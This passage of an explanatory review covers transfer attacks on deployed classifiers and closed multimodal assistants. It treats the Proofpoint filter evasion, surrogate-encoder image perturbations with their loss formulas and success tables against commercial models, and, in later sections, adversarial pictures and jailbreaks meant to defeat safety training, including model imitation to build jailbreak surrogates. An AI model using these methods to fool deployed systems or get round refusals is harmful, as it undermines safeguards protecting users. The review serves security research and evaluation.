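Under the same assumptions, memory helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a fake sign. A fake that fools the system on only 5% of readings has a 64% chance of being recognised at least once. The true figures would differ because real readings of one sign are not independent, but the success rate per image is still a poor guide to what the car will do. The researchers therefore designed new measures of success that model this memory, and used them to reassess earlier attacks.

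Memory of this kind would make signs harder to hide even if the manufacturer published every weight. A low attack success rate on the road is therefore weak evidence that secrecy protected the classifier, since it could equally result from the rest of the system or from a poor match between the academic surrogate and the car's model.

### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security used a surrogate to get past Proofpoint's commercial email filter. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter gives each word in a message a numerical score based on several variables and marks the message as spam if the total is too low. The filter also wrote scores into email headers, the technical lines that travel with a message. Anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the classifier, study the copy to learn what the filter favoured, and write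 malicious messages that would receive better scores, according to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

The researchers did this and got messages past the live system. They did not need the filter's weights or training data, because the headers supplied labelled examples. Even without the scores, an attacker who could see whether test messages arrived would have had a yes-or-no label for each.

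The public records give no success rate and don't compare the attack with ordinary rewording of spam, so they don't show how much the copied model helped. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), as recorded by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The case is also in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry, labels the case an "exercise", meaning that researchers carried it out. The case proves that the method can work on a product in use, but not that any criminal has used it.

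### What real attackers do

The best-known sceptical paper on this question is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese and colleagues. They could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). The US standards institute, NIST (2025), recounts one of their cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, used several models and sent the pages it was unsure about to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 of these pages and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising them.

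PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* records that the MITRE catalogue classes this case as an "incident" with an unknown attacker, so unlike the Proofpoint exercise, it is evidence of criminal use. NIST's other examples are just as low-tech. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Prosecutors later said a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a \$2.5 million unemployment fraud.

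These cases show that people try to fool deployed classifiers and that simple methods sometimes work. They can't show how often attackers use a surrogate. The 100 phishing examples are 2.2% of the pages the detector marked as uncertain, not of all the pages it processed. A page that fooled the detector completely would not have been in that set, and an analyst might not notice a small optimised perturbation in a page that was. Case catalogues contain only attacks that someone noticed and chose to report, so they have the same weakness.

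The absence of known gradient attacks fits what one would expect of practical attackers. Training a surrogate takes data, skill and time, and someone who can get past a filter by blurring a logo has little reason to train one. Mao and colleagues' results with random patterns also suggest that gradients may not always add much when the attacker accepts any wrong answer and doesn't mind visible noise.

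*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors. It calls such attacks impractical because outsiders can't read a deployed model's gradients, can't easily query it, and can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. It considers simple, blind changes a more realistic threat. The first objection doesn't apply to transfer attacks, which use a surrogate model's gradients. The limits on what an attacker can change are a stronger objection, and Li's experiments don't answer it because they altered only lists of numbers.

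*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats the difference between attackers with and without gradients as smaller. Its attack uses gradients to pick promising changes to a file, tries many of them, and keeps the best. The researchers assume that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search but pick the candidates at random. If so, a test with gradients estimates what that attacker could achieve by trial and error, given enough unnoticed attempts.

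### NIST's position on transfer and secrecy

NIST treats black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. Its taxonomy lists transfer as a standard method for these attacks, using a surrogate trained either on the target's answers or without any queries. It names two main factors behind transfer, the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, both taken from Demontis and colleagues, but omits their third, the alignment between the two models' gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on labels, but the taxonomy says they used scores, so a reader could wrongly infer that hiding the scores would have stopped the attack.

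NIST's guidance on secrecy is qualified. Model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, so preventing it can block those that require the weights or architecture. NIST cites results showing that exact extraction is impossible and that building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. But transfer attacks do not need an accurate copy, so these results give little assurance against them. NIST also warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and systems that detect suspicious queries. Differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about individual training records, offers no guarantee against extraction because it protects the data, not the model.

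NIST names three classes of defence that have proved resilient against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. None of them relies on hiding the model. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's answer can't change within a given range of inputs, but the computation it requires limits it to certain kinds and sizes of network.

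## Tests on closed language and multimodal models

The best transfer attacks now fool several commercial assistants on most of the images tested, even though the attacker has no label to aim at and no obvious model to copy. Assistants such as GPT, Claude and Gemini answer in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and their providers don't publish the weights or the design of the part that processes images.

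### Public image encoders as surrogates

Most current models that read images have three parts. An encoder $f$ turns the picture $x$ into lists of numbers, called features, usually one list for the whole picture and one for each small patch. A projector $M$ converts the features into the form that a language model $L$ uses for words, and the language model writes the answer:

$$\text{answer} = L\big(M(f(x)),\ \text{question}\big).$$

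The language model receives the encoder's features, not the pixels. If a small perturbation makes the features for an image of a dog resemble those for a bowl of fruit, the language model will probably write about fruit.

Developers often take the image encoder from a public family such as CLIP, which is trained to give a picture and its caption similar features. Anyone can download CLIP and compute its gradients. A provider that trains its own encoder still wants it to capture what a picture shows, so the encoder may learn many of the same features, including fragile ones.

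To choose what the assistant will see, the attacker picks a second picture, here called the goal image, and moves the first picture's features towards those of the goal image. With $M$ public encoders $f_1,\dots,f_M$, the basic attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\ f_m(x_{\text{goal}})\big)\Big].$$

Each term of the loss is zero when an encoder's features for the two pictures point in the same direction. If one perturbation gives cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 on two encoders, and another gives 0.6 on both, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the second, which works moderately well on both encoders. The attack needs no label and no query to the assistant.

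Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the perturbation in such an attack must change the features in the target's encoder, and that this change must then persist through the projector and the language model. Even when two models share an encoder, an attack can work much better on one than on the other because their later parts differ.

### GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash

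The newest measurements are in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, by Jia, Qin and colleagues. In August 2026 they attacked five commercial models with their method, IAU-FOA, using 1,000 image pairs per model and a max-norm budget of 16/255. The surrogates were three versions of CLIP, the small open model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

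Each target model described the altered picture and the goal image in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as a success if the score was at least 0.5. In GPT-4o's instructions, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. The table gives success rates over all 1,000 pairs, with two earlier attacks for comparison.

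| Target model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA | Average similarity, IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% | 0.509 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% | 0.492 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% | 0.471 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% | 0.592 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 0.647 |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% | 0.542 |

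Chance agreement can explain very little of this. In the same team's tests on six slightly older commercial models, two weak attacks with the same budget had average success rates of 0.1% and 0.6%, so descriptions of unrelated pictures almost never reach the threshold. The successful attempts were still imperfect imitations, with an average score of at most $0.542/0.667 \approx 0.81$ even if every failed attempt scored zero. A stricter threshold would give lower success rates.

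The altered pictures look much more like the originals than the ones Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai in 2016. The published image-quality figures for the three examples that Jia and colleagues display imply a root-mean-square change of about 7 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 31 for the pictures sent to Clarifai.

IAU-FOA refines the basic objective by grouping each picture's patch features into ten clusters and matching them to clusters from the goal image, so that details as well as the overall impression move towards the goal. It also averages gradients over five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance. On the six older models, using 100 pairs each, the full method succeeded 85.5% of the time. Removing the patch matching lowered this to 69.2%, and removing the altered copies lowered it to 67.5%. The method's rule for weighting the encoders mattered less,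 since replacing it with equal weights gave 80.0% and with random weights 81.7%.

The team also used those 100-pair tests to choose some of the attack's settings, which an attacker without access to the targets could not have done. This does not seem to have inflated the headline result much. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the same six models with 1,000 pairs, about ten points lower than with 100, but both competing attacks also dropped by about ten points, so the smaller sample was probably easier for every method. The reported tuning did not involve the five models tested in August.

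### FRA-Attack and reasoning modes

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) reported a similar attack called FRA-Attack. It used the same budget, 1,000 image pairs and three CLIP encoders, and GPT-4o again compared the descriptions. Success rates, from lowest to highest, were 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 46.9% on GPT-5.2, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash, 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6.

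The method filters the surrogates' gradient $g$ before each step. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the gradient as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. The attack shrinks each pattern according to its fineness $d$, which runs from 0 to 1, and then converts the result back:

$$\tilde g = \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\Big((1-d)^{1.5}\cdot\mathrm{DCT}(g)\Big).$$

The filter leaves a pattern halfway along the scale with about 35% of its strength, on the reasoning that fine patterns in the gradient tend to reflect quirks of the surrogate. A second component compares the two pictures using the features that vary most sharply from patch to patch. The filter did not always help. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack reached 53.1% without it and 50.8% with it.

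Using several surrogates mattered more. With a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate, FRA-Attack succeeded on only 6% of the images against GPT-5.4, 14% against Gemini 3 Flash and 23% against Claude Opus 4.6. A company that tested its model only with attacks built on one public encoder would have badly underestimated the risk.

Letting the models reason before answering made almost no difference. With reasoning switched on, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack takes effect before reasoning begins, so the model reasons from an image it has already misread. However, the models were only asked to describe an image. They might recover more often in a task that gave them reason to doubt the image, such as checking it against other documents.

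### Weaker results for direct transfer

Zhang and colleagues set an easier goal. Their untargeted attack succeeds if the assistant's description no longer fits the original picture. By default it uses one CLIP encoder and an average budget of 8/255. In this form, direct transfer to commercial models was weak, succeeding on no more than about 20% of the pictures against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash even at 16/255.

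The attack did somewhat better on tasks with a definite answer. When GPT-4o sorted small photographs into ten classes, its error rate rose from 2.2% to 32.0%, and Gemini's rose from 8.0% to 31.8%. On questions about text in images, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 19.4% to 43.0% and Gemini's from 17.2% to 38.0%. The team also altered 100 chest X-rays, and it reports that GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of them. It gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes the attack caused.

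They then used three CLIP encoders together and added random changes to the input during the attack, both standard ways to improve transfer. The rates rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. Three older attacks with the same two additions reached between 36.9% and 64.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from these general methods, as it had on ImageNet classifiers, and a smaller part came from the new objective.

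That objective focuses on the parts of the picture that a caption would mention. The researchers had found that models often attend to different parts of a picture. To compare two models, they took the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one set. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.11. The open assistant LLaVA and the CLIP encoder it is built on scored 0.112, no better than chance. LLaVA agreed better with a map of the regions that matched the picture's caption, scoring 0.223.

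The attack uses this map to decide how far each pixel may change:

$$\epsilon_{ij} = 0.2\,\epsilon + 0.8\,\epsilon\,\frac{m_{ij}}{\bar m},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the pixel's relevance to the caption and $\bar m$ the average relevance. The average limit is still $\epsilon$, but individual pixels can exceed it. If the average relevance is 0.25, a pixel with relevance 1 may change by 27/255 when $\epsilon$ is 8/255. The rival attacks had to keep every pixel within 8/255. When Zhang and colleagues gave their own attack the same uniform limit, it succeeded on 48.8% of the pictures against LLaVA, 31.2% against Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% against InternVL3. The best older attack had reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%, so much of the reported advantage depends on how one counts the budget.

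### How far to trust the attackers' own figures

In all three studies, the researchers who designed the winning attack also ran the comparison and chose its settings and judge. No outside group has yet published a check of IAU-FOA on the August models.

Two of the teams ran the same older attacks on the same models, which provides a partial check on the test procedure. For M-Attack-v2, which neither team designed, Jia and colleagues report success rates of 38.3% on GPT-5.4 and 63.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Yuan and colleagues report 37.9% and 62.9%. The teams agree less about AdvDiffVLM, a weaker attack. Its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 27.7% in one study and 1% in the other, which used only 100 pairs for it. The first study also let this attack exceed the usual budget. Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge and drew their images from the same two collections, so their close agreement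 on M-Attack-v2 does not rule out a flaw in the judge or the data.

Zhang and colleagues compared four automated judges on 100 descriptions from their own untargeted attack. Pairs of judges agreed about 90% of the time (range 84% to 98%), and all four gave the same verdict on 82 descriptions. Using a different judge could therefore shift a success rate by several points, but the choice of judge alone is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one between 31.5% and 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

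### Pictures meant to defeat safety training

Besides making a model misread a picture, an attacker might try to build a picture that makes the model comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) and Rando and colleagues (2024) tested such pictures on vision-language models and could not get them to transfer from one model to another.

The difference may arise because a perception attack has a target that doesn't depend on any particular model. Every good encoder has to represent a photograph of a bowl of fruit as something like fruit. By pulling a picture's representation towards that of the photograph on several encoders, the attacker searches for features that the encoders had to learn for their common task. No ordinary photograph means "comply with this request", so the attacker has to find a picture that happens to have this effect inside a certain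 language model, and another developer's model need not respond in the same way.

A perception attack relies on the language model to describe accurately whatever features it receives, but a perturbation meant to overcome a refusal has to change the language model's behaviour, despite training intended to prevent that. Developers do this training separately, with their own examples and rules, so their models may differ more in what they refuse than in what they recognise.

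This explanation assumes that real models compute more similar functions when describing a photograph than when deciding whether to refuse, whereas Gupta and colleagues' explanation likens pictures to internal perturbations. The assumption seems plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

The methods of the time may also partly explain the failures. Yuan and colleagues ran four older perception attacks on 100 pairs against six closed models, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time. Those results alone might have suggested that misleading pictures do not transfer to closed models either. A fair comparison would test attacks for both goals with the same encoders, budget and targets, and with equal effort to improve each attack.

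### Text attacks and similar models

For text, the corresponding attack is a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get a harmful answer that safety training is meant to prevent. Jailbreaks found on open models have worked on closed ones, but not reliably.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict when jailbreaks transfer between models. They compared 20 models with public weights, using a fixed set of 10,329 known attack prompts and ten answers to each. To measure how similar two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each one, listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models' lists divided by the number found in either. If half of every list matched, the score would be $50/150$, or one third.

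The more alike two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues had found another standard similarity measure misleading for attacks on internal representations, so the result may depend on how similarity is measured.

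Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two models' representations became more alike, and attacks found on the imitator worked better on the original. This is model extraction used to build a surrogate. A closed service could not prevent it by refusing harmful requests, because the imitator learns from the ordinary answers that customers pay for. The targets in these experiments had public weights, however, so the results do not show how well the approach works against a commercial system.

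### Closed models with public parts

Zhang and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much an attacker gains by knowing which image encoder a model uses. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14. With that encoder as the only surrogate, their attack succeeded on 55.4% of the pictures. The rate was 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP (another encoder trained on images and captions), and 19.6% with a version of DINOv2. Guessing the wrong encoder lowered the success rate by 19 to 36 percentage points.

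A company that puts an unmodified public encoder into a closed product gives up part of its secrecy, because attackers can compute exact gradients for the encoder. Keeping the encoder's name private helps against an attacker who tries one badly chosen surrogate, but much less against one who attacks several encoders together, especially if they include the right one or a close relative. Retraining the encoder, or choosing one that resists attack, could make attacks harder, though the encoder-swap experiments in the previous sections suggest that robust public encoders can share weaknesses too.

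Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this applies to GPT, Claude or Gemini. The high success rates could come from public components, or from separately built encoders that learned similar things from similar data. Closed models were not consistently harder to fool by transfer than open ones. FRA-Attack succeeded on 76.8% of the pictures against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 57.3% against Llama 3.2 11B and 28.0% against Gemma 3 27B, which both have public weights. Anyone can also use those weights to attack the two models directly, which would probably work better.

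Companies can also process pictures before passing them to the model. Jia and colleagues tried six such steps on the older commercial models. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success from 85.5% to 80.3%, a simple median filter lowered it to 60.5%, and DISCO, a network that reconstructs images, lowered it to 58.7%. The attack had not been adapted to any of these steps. The tests also don't show how much the processing would worsen the models' descriptions of ordinary pictures.

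### How quickly the results age

Jia and colleagues used six commercial models in their main comparison and already needed a second set of tests to cover newer releases. The next table compares three of the older models with a later model from the same company.

| Attack | GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-v2 | 45.4% → 32.3% | 72.3% → 66.9% | 52.5% → 55.3% |
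| MPCAttack | 45.3% → 31.5% | 72.4% → 68.3% | 67.3% → 71.3% |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6% → 61.4% | 82.2% → 75.6% | 77.6% → 81.2% |

All three attacks became less effective on the newer GPT and Claude models and slightly more effective on the newer Gemini. The providers may have changed the encoder, the preprocessing or the language model, and the tests cannot separate the effects of these changes. None of the updates stopped the attacks. The better of the two older methods scored 13 points lower on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5, but IAU-FOA's score on GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points higher than that older method's score on GPT-5.5.

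An attack's success rate can change more over a longer period. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack gives a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Jia and colleagues measured 21.9% for the same attack against GPT-5.4, and Yuan and colleagues measured 23.4%. The original test may have defined success differently, so the true fall could be smaller. IAU-FOA reached 67.2% against GPT-5.4, so a company that tested the model only with M-Attack would have missed about two thirds of the successes an attacker could get with IAU-FOA.
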